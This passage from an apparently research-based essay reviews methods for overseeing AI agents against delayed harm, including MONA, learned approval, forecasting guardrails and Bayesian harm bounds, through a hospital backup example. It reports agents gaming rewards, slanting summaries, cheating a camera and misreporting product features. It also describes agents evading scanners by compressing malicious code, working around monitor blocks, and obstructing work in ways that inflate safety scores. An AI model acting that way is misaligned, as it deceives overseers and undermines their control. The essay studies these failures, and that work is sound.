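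The model trained with MONA received the same rewards for each step, but the reward for the final decision no longer counted towards the summary. A slanted summary therefore earned no extra reward, which prevented the slant without anyone having to notice it. The model scored about 0.4, and switching nationalities made no difference.

The same thing could happen at the hospital. Suppose engineers reward the agent for free disk space and penalize it when the backup test reports a problem. Ordinary training might teach the agent to remove the test one week so it can shrink the backups the next week without a penalty. With MONA, the agent gets no credit for removing the test based on the space it gains a week later.

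### Harm that nobody planned

The agent in the original hospital example had no such plan and was only tidying. MONA would therefore reward the removal, based on the little disk space it frees and the overseer's approval. MONA can take away the agent's incentive to plan harm, but a harmful action may still earn a reward for innocent reasons. The 200 cuts to the backup period would earn rewards in the same way, since each looks useful on its own.

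Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces the best possible behaviour if the approval correctly measures each action's long-term value. But an overseer who could give that approval would already know not to remove the backup test. For delayed harm that nobody foresees, the difficulty is then in giving the correct approval that the proof assumes.

An AI trained with MONA also misses good plans that the overseer wouldn't understand. The researchers give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, making a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they thought MONA wasn't yet worth this drawback and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

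### When the approval is learned

People can't rate every step of a long training run, so a model would probably have to learn to give the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in another MONA environment, a small grid where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. The game ends when a camera pointed at the hole detects a box going in. The agent can score twice by pushing another box in front of the camera.

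In the MONA researchers' released results, an agent with ordinary training cheated like this 91.5% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

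Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The training runs were also short, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the cheating back. So the result shows that learned approval can be too weak to teach the task, but it doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

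Heath's classifiers also learned from examples already marked as cheating, which are easy to mark in a game where everybody knows what the cheat is. A model that learned approval from the hospital's veto data would be much like an imitating monitor and would miss the same harms.

### Two ways to mislead an overseer

The two proposals conflict because they guard against different kinds of deception. If people judge an AI system's actions before seeing the outcome, the system can gain by making those actions sound good, whereas judging the outcome lets it gain by making the outcome look good, perhaps through steps that nobody would approve of if they understood them.

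Farquhar and colleagues used the loan test to show the danger of judging outcomes. They passed the summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval instead of rating the summary itself. The model being trained soon learned to slant its summaries again, because a slanted summary led the copy to the answer that scored well.

They rank methods of approval by how much each depends on outcomes. The overseer's own prediction is among the safest. Asking a prediction market, where people bet on the result, is riskier because traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly bet that the model would score well, without telling anyone why. Playing out the action in an accurate simulator is riskier still, and if the agent also acts in a perfect simulator, its incentives are much like those of ordinary training. They argue that for future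 systems more capable than people, relying on foresight and dealing with flattery by other means would be safer than hindsight simulation.

In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah were less concerned about prediction markets and large forecasting exercises, as long as nobody checked the real outcomes. In the discussion below the post, Shah also recommended showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate result of each action, which would catch many simple mistakes. At the hospital, though, the overseer would see only that removing the backup test had freed a little disk space.

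Liang and colleagues found a small example of the outcome problem in their own work. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the available dishwashers had them, one for $950 and one for $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did. During training, the simulated customer had learned only about the item it bought, so an expensive but suitable dishwasher still looked like a good outcome. An overseer who sees only part of a simulated future could be misled in the same way.

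MONA has the opposite weakness. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agent still has an incentive to make each step look good to the person approving it, which is close to the problem hindsight simulation is meant to solve. They consider this less dangerous because a single action is easier to check than a long plan and usually does less damage. That may often be true of deliberate deception, but removing the backup test was a single action, and the overseer checked it without seeing the danger.

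### Using the judgment only to block

The warning about simulated outcomes is that an agent trained on judgments of them can learn to produce outcomes that look good in the simulator. The warning mostly doesn't apply if the judgments only train a separate monitor and the agent never learns from the monitor's decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues similarly distinguish between using a monitor to catch bad behavior and using it to train the agent. They imagine an agent that earns money by emailing people malicious code, and a scanner that checks everything it sends. The scanner would probably catch the code. But if engineers also used the scanner's results to train the agent, it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. They compare this to antibiotic resistance, where a weak drug leaves behind the bacteria it can't kill.

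It is hard to keep a monitor's decisions from influencing an agent's training. An agent that keeps learning while a monitor blocks some of its actions will learn which actions get through, even if engineers never use a block as a penalty. The Road Runner agent did this when it found a new way to die. Engineers who test several versions of an agent and release the one with the fewest blocked actions also select for actions that the monitor misses, though much more weakly than training would.

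An agent can also get around a block without any further training. If the monitor stops it from deleting the backup test, it may try to run the test only once a year, simply because that also saves resources. The simulation would have to show that this is almost as dangerous as deleting the test. An agent with harmful goals of its own could look for actions whose effects appear only after the simulation ends.

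Simulated outcomes are therefore best suited to catching accidental harm, because nobody is trying to fool the simulator. MONA is better suited to preventing harmful plans that an agent would otherwise learn because they earn reward. A developer could use both by training the agent on far-sighted approval and training a separate monitor on vetoes from overseers who had seen simulated futures. None of these experiments tested that combination.

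## Forecasting consequences in place of imitating judgments

A monitor could forecast an action's consequences and then judge the forecast, instead of predicting what an overseer would say about the action. This splits the overseer's job into prediction and evaluation. It still takes foresight to work out that deleting the backup test could lead to the hospital losing its records, but almost none to recognise that losing them is bad.

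### Looking ahead with a simulator

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, built an early monitor of this kind for simulated robots and other moving objects. People marked states as dangerous, and four neural networks learned to predict their marks, much as in the Atari experiments. The system also learned a simulator from the agent's experience, again in four versions so that their errors would partly average out. Before each action, the monitor went through three steps:

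1. It ran the agent's current behaviour forward in the simulator, for up to ten steps.
2. It gave each imagined state a danger score, averaged over the networks and simulators.
3. It took the highest score along the way. If that exceeded a threshold, a planner searched for a safer sequence of actions and carried out the first of them.

Two of the five tasks show what looking ahead adds. In both, a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In the first, the puck can stop at once, so a last-moment correction is enough. In the second, its top speed is 0.025 units per step and it can slow by only 0.002 per step, so it needs about 13 steps to stop from full speed. A monitor in the 2017 style, which judged only the present step, worked in the first task but failed in the second and in all three robot tasks. The monitor that looked ahead almost eliminated catastrophes in both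 puck tasks and greatly reduced them in the others. The researchers also penalised the agent for approaching danger and encouraged it to explore safe areas, which may account for some of the improvement.

People only had to mark the obstacle itself, which took about 0.1 seconds per label, compared with 0.8 seconds in Pong. They didn't need to think about stopping distances because the simulator handled those.

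At the hospital, a person could just as quickly mark "the records are gone and no backup opens" as dangerous, but the simulator would be harder to build. Xu and colleagues began with 100,000 steps of random behaviour, and they sometimes started the agent next to the obstacle to collect more examples of danger. A hospital can't collect examples by deleting jobs at random and repeatedly losing its records. The researchers also had to choose how far ahead to look in each task, which requires some understanding of the danger. Ten steps were enough for the puck, but the hospital would need to look much further ahead than ten days.

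### Forecasting with language models

Language models may partly solve the data problem, because their training text already describes many failed disks and useless backups. Chen and colleagues use a language model as the world model in SafePred. The model predicts in words how a proposed action will change the screen and then how it will affect the rest of the task, for example by creating an obstacle that nobody can remove. It checks both predictions against written safety rules and gives a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose a different action. The long-term prediction doesn't cover a fixed number of steps, because the researchers think step-by-step simulation is unreliable.

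The SafePred paper tests the method on delayed risk using 44 tasks selected from an existing benchmark by four criteria. One criterion was whether an action makes future problems harder to detect, as removing the backup test does. Without a guardrail, the agent already followed the safety rules in 41 of the 44 tasks, which left little room for improvement. With SafePred it followed them in all 44. A general safety prompt achieved the same result, but the agent then completed only one task. The paper gives a completion rate of 35% for SafePred on these tasks, but that is the rate for the whole benchmark of 100 tasks. The paper's other figures imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred, compared with 10 without a guardrail.

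The test counted a task as safe if the agent broke no rule, and did not check whether harm arrived later. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks do not cover delayed and cumulative harms.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) uses a small recurrent network instead of a written forecast, which cuts the time per decision to about 25 milliseconds. The network keeps a running summary of the agent's work and predicts how the proposed action will change it. It then produces one score for the immediate hazard and another for the risk that has built up over the run. A high immediate score blocks the action, a high combined score puts it on hold, and anything else passes. In the paper's example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Together these steps expose confidential data, even though each one looks routine.

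The labels for built-up risk start from the first hazardous action in each recorded run and work backwards. For a step that comes d steps before the hazard, the label is

exp(−(d − 1) / 1.5) if d is 1, 2 or 3, and 0 if d is larger

This gives 1, 0.51 and 0.26 for the last three steps before the hazard. On a benchmark designed for risks that build up, DreamGuard intervened before the hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, an average of 3.6 steps ahead, and interrupted 3.7% of safe runs. It had trained on other runs from the same benchmark, and the percentages suggest a test set of only about 27 unsafe runs. On a broader security benchmark, it intervened early in only 34.8% of unsafe runs.

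*JANUS* trains a guard to forecast how an agent's run will continue before judging whether the run is safe. The forecast can extend to the end of the run, however many steps remain. The researchers simulated agents' work and cut each run at important decisions. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, labelled the part before each cut as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe and summarised what came after, producing 75,180 examples. During training, half the reward for a forecast depended on how well it matched the real continuation, and half on whether it helped the guard choose the right label.

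The guard cut the average rate of successful attacks and other unsafe outcomes on four benchmarks from 39.7% to 7.1%. The forecasts seem to have contributed a lot. On the three benchmarks where the researchers tested this, the rate was 7.2% for the full system and 14.9% when they left forecasting out of the training. Giving the guard a summary of what actually happened later lowered the rate to 5.2%. But the guard also relied on evidence that appeared late. When it could see only the first quarter of each run, the rate was 28.0%.

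### Whose future the guard predicts

These guardrails mostly predict what the agent will do. JANUS is instructed to predict the agent's likely next actions and their immediate outcomes, and DreamGuard's labels depend on finding a hazardous action somewhere in the run. After removing the backup test, the hospital's agent continues tidying and finishes its work. Unless a labeller recognised the removal as hazardous, the whole run would count as safe, and training would teach the guard to allow it.

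JANUS is meant to catch some harms to shared systems. In its opening example, an agent wants to update a graphics driver to train a model, but the update would break software the agent had set up earlier. That setup is on record, so the guard has the information it needs to connect it to the update. The hospital's agent didn't set up the backup test, and its history has no record of what the test is for.

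Even a correct warning might not stop the removal. JANUS blocks only actions it labels "unsafe", which means that harmful action will follow. It would probably label "Bad backups may go unnoticed" as "potentially unsafe" and allow the removal. A 1 in 243 chance of harm is too low for the "unsafe" label, even though it is more than enough reason to block the action.

### Does forecasting make agents safer?

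In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the forecasts separately from the decisions based on them. They tested four models as agents on digital office work and simulated household tasks. Some agents worked without forecasts, some could request them, and some had to pass a forecast-based check before acting. The table shows how the compulsory check changed the results. The digital scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the percentage of household tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety.

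| Agent's model | Digital safety | Digital completion | Safe household success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 → 85.10 | 83.63 → 82.41 | 22.98 → 22.36 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 → 72.20 | 88.07 → 88.16 | 20.38 → 32.98 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 → 74.50 | 85.69 → 77.26 | 28.29 → 21.15 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 → 78.29 | 89.81 → 85.15 | 27.50 → 26.00 |

The check made all four agents safer on digital work, though two of them completed noticeably less of it. On household tasks, only Gemini's rate of safe success improved. The check also multiplied the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a language model processes, by about 6.3 on digital tasks and 3.2 on household ones.

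Forecasts had less effect when they were optional. On digital work, agents asked for a forecast in 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the change corrected an unsafe action in at most 20% of cases. In the recorded reasoning, some agents took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of their existing plans.

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts themselves by giving seven models the beginning of recorded runs and asking them to predict whether the proposed action, or a particular later one, would be risky. The predictions reached up to the sixth action in digital work and the third in household tasks. For several models, recall fell sharply after the first action while overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Qwen3.5-27B's recall on digital work was lower at every later action than at the first, whichever rules and forecasting method the researchers used.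 The performance of one model built to simulate agents' environments declined less when it judged later actions directly.

Accuracy can stay high despite this decline because most actions are safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and a model raises no false alarms. If it catches 40 of the risky ones, its recall is 80% and its accuracy is 99%. If it catches only 10, recall falls to 20%, but accuracy is still 96%. The fall in recall is worrying for delayed harm because the test extended at most six actions ahead, and the harm to the hospital could come weeks after the agent has stopped acting.

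### When a high safety score means obstruction

The researchers also reversed the forecasts, so that the check blocked what it had judged safe and allowed what it had judged risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with the real forecasts, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that gets almost nothing done has little opportunity to break a rule, so a safety score is weak evidence of a monitor's foresight unless completion also stays high.

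In a milder test, they replaced the explanation of each risk with irrelevant text. Qwen's safety score rose slightly, from 85.1 to 88.6, and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The researchers take this as evidence that agents don't use the forecasts faithfully. It is weaker evidence than the reversal, because the check still received the original verdict on each action. Blocking actions seems to have kept the agents safe, and the explanations seem to have helped them find another way to finish the task.

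Accurate information about the next step didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and used the real result, Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen's and GLM's fell slightly. A trial run like this would reveal nothing wrong at the hospital.

One household case shows how an agent can go ahead with a dangerous action after a correct warning. The agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The check blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first, but the simulation didn't allow that. The agent proposed the same action again. This time the forecaster gave a risk of 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the agent poured the water with the strip still on.

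### Putting a bound on the chance of harm

If 0.45 had meant a 45% chance of an accident, nobody would have allowed the pouring. A more principled guardrail would estimate an actual probability and allow for the possibility that its picture of the world is wrong. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. The highest estimate of harm from any member is certain to be at least as high as the correct member's. But one member with a wild theory could then block everything, so the method also considers how plausible each theory is. For a proposed action, it selects the theory with the highest value of

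P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory, data)

and uses that theory's probability of harm as a cautious estimate. The researchers prove that, with enough independent observations, this estimate will be at least as high as the true probability.

In the earlier example, a job that looks unused has a 1% chance of being essential. Removing it has a 1 in 27 chance of losing the records if it is essential, and a 1 in 100,000 chance if it isn't. Multiplying each theory's probability by its chance of loss gives about 0.00037 for the theory that the job is essential and 0.00001 for the theory that it isn't, so the monitor uses the 1 in 27 estimate and blocks the removal. If the job had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being essential, the second theory would have the larger product, and the monitor would allow the removal.

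Between these cases, the method can be too cautious. If the chance that the job is essential is 1 in 2,000, the monitor still selects the first theory and uses 1 in 27. Averaging the two theories gives an expected loss of about $29, less than the $50 cost of keeping the job.

The proof also requires the monitor to give the true theory some weight from the start. If none of the monitor's theories includes the possibility that this job is the only check on the backups, making the monitor more cautious won't help.

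*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using such a predictor as a guardrail against harm from other AI systems, including long-term harm. The predictor would also consider several plausible readings of a safety rule and could point to the safest option if some of those readings implied harm.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory further. Under its proposal, the training data would mark most text as something somebody said, not as a fact. The predictor could then learn that administrators often call a job unused without itself concluding that the job is unused. This avoids the main weakness of a monitor that imitates human judgments. The predictor would also never receive a reward for the effects of its predictions, so training would give it no direct reason to steer events.

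The guardrail compares acting with doing nothing. It withholds an output when

log-odds of harm if the output is released − log-odds of harm if it is withheld > α

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and α is a threshold that people choose. Comparing the two avoids blocking an action because of dangers that would exist anyway. But the rule measures a relative increase. Raising the chance of lost records from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 27 counts about the same as raising it from 1 in a million to 38 in a million, although the second increase costs the hospital only about $37 on average.

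Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that hides danger in a coordinated way. The proof doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, and the failure at the hospital would most likely be an error of this kind. They also specify what the labelling of text must achieve, but they don't provide a finished method.

### The judgments that people still make

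Even with forecasting, people must still decide which outcomes count as harm, how bad they are and how much risk to accept. Deciding what counts as harm is often much easier than predicting it, since most people know, for example, that a hospital shouldn't lose its records. The decision is harder when damage is gradual or people disagree about what matters.

Acceptable risk is harder to judge, because people have trouble telling very small probabilities apart. But the hospital could discuss the cost of lost records with its doctors and managers and set it once, instead of relying on whoever sees each request. The monitor could then apply the rule q × L > c from the earlier example, using its own forecast for q.

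The guardrails for language-model agents don't yet offer this choice in a usable form. SafePred's threshold applies to a severity score. DreamGuard's thresholds come from the share of safe runs that its designers are willing to interrupt. Neither system's thresholds correspond to a chance of losing the records, so a manager who wanted to limit that chance to 1 in 20,000 wouldn't know where to set them.

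Another advantage of a forecast over a veto is that events can prove it wrong. If a monitor predicts that 1 in 27 removals of this kind will lead to lost records, investigators can compare that rate with the share that do among the removals it allows. As with veto data, they would not have outcomes for the removals it blocks.

### Forecasting the hospital's losses

In the original case, a useful forecaster would first find out what the job does. It could read the script, look for other jobs that test the backups, and find none. It would then need rough figures for how often updates damage backups and how often disks fail.

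The forecaster counts the careless technician as an imperfect safeguard and estimates how often warnings fail. If technicians act on nine warnings out of ten, a warning system cuts the expected loss from removing the test from about $4,100 to $410. That is a good reason to have the system, but keeping the test is still worth $50.

Forecasting probably helps most with the extortionist. The monitor only has to predict how often attacks force hospitals to restore their records, not who will attack or when. Suppose a hospital has a 1 in 100 chance of needing such a restore in the coming year, and a one in three chance that its backups will be unreadable by then. The removal then carries a 1 in 300 chance of a $1 million loss, or about $3,300 on average. The calculation doesn't include the extortionist's guilt, and the forecaster can keep it out of a person's judgment too by showing them only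 the final state, "no backup opens".

Even a perfect forecaster could fail to stop the 200 small cuts if it considers one request at a time. Blocking any one cut would still leave the backup period too short, so comparing each cut with doing nothing never triggers a block.

The monitor should instead forecast what happens if it allows every request of this kind. Allowing them all leads to a backup period of under seven days, which a person who runs backups would recognise as dangerous. The hospital could then set a minimum of 30 days. A monitor that tracked the current setting would allow the first 144 cuts and block the rest, without needing to predict the disk failure.
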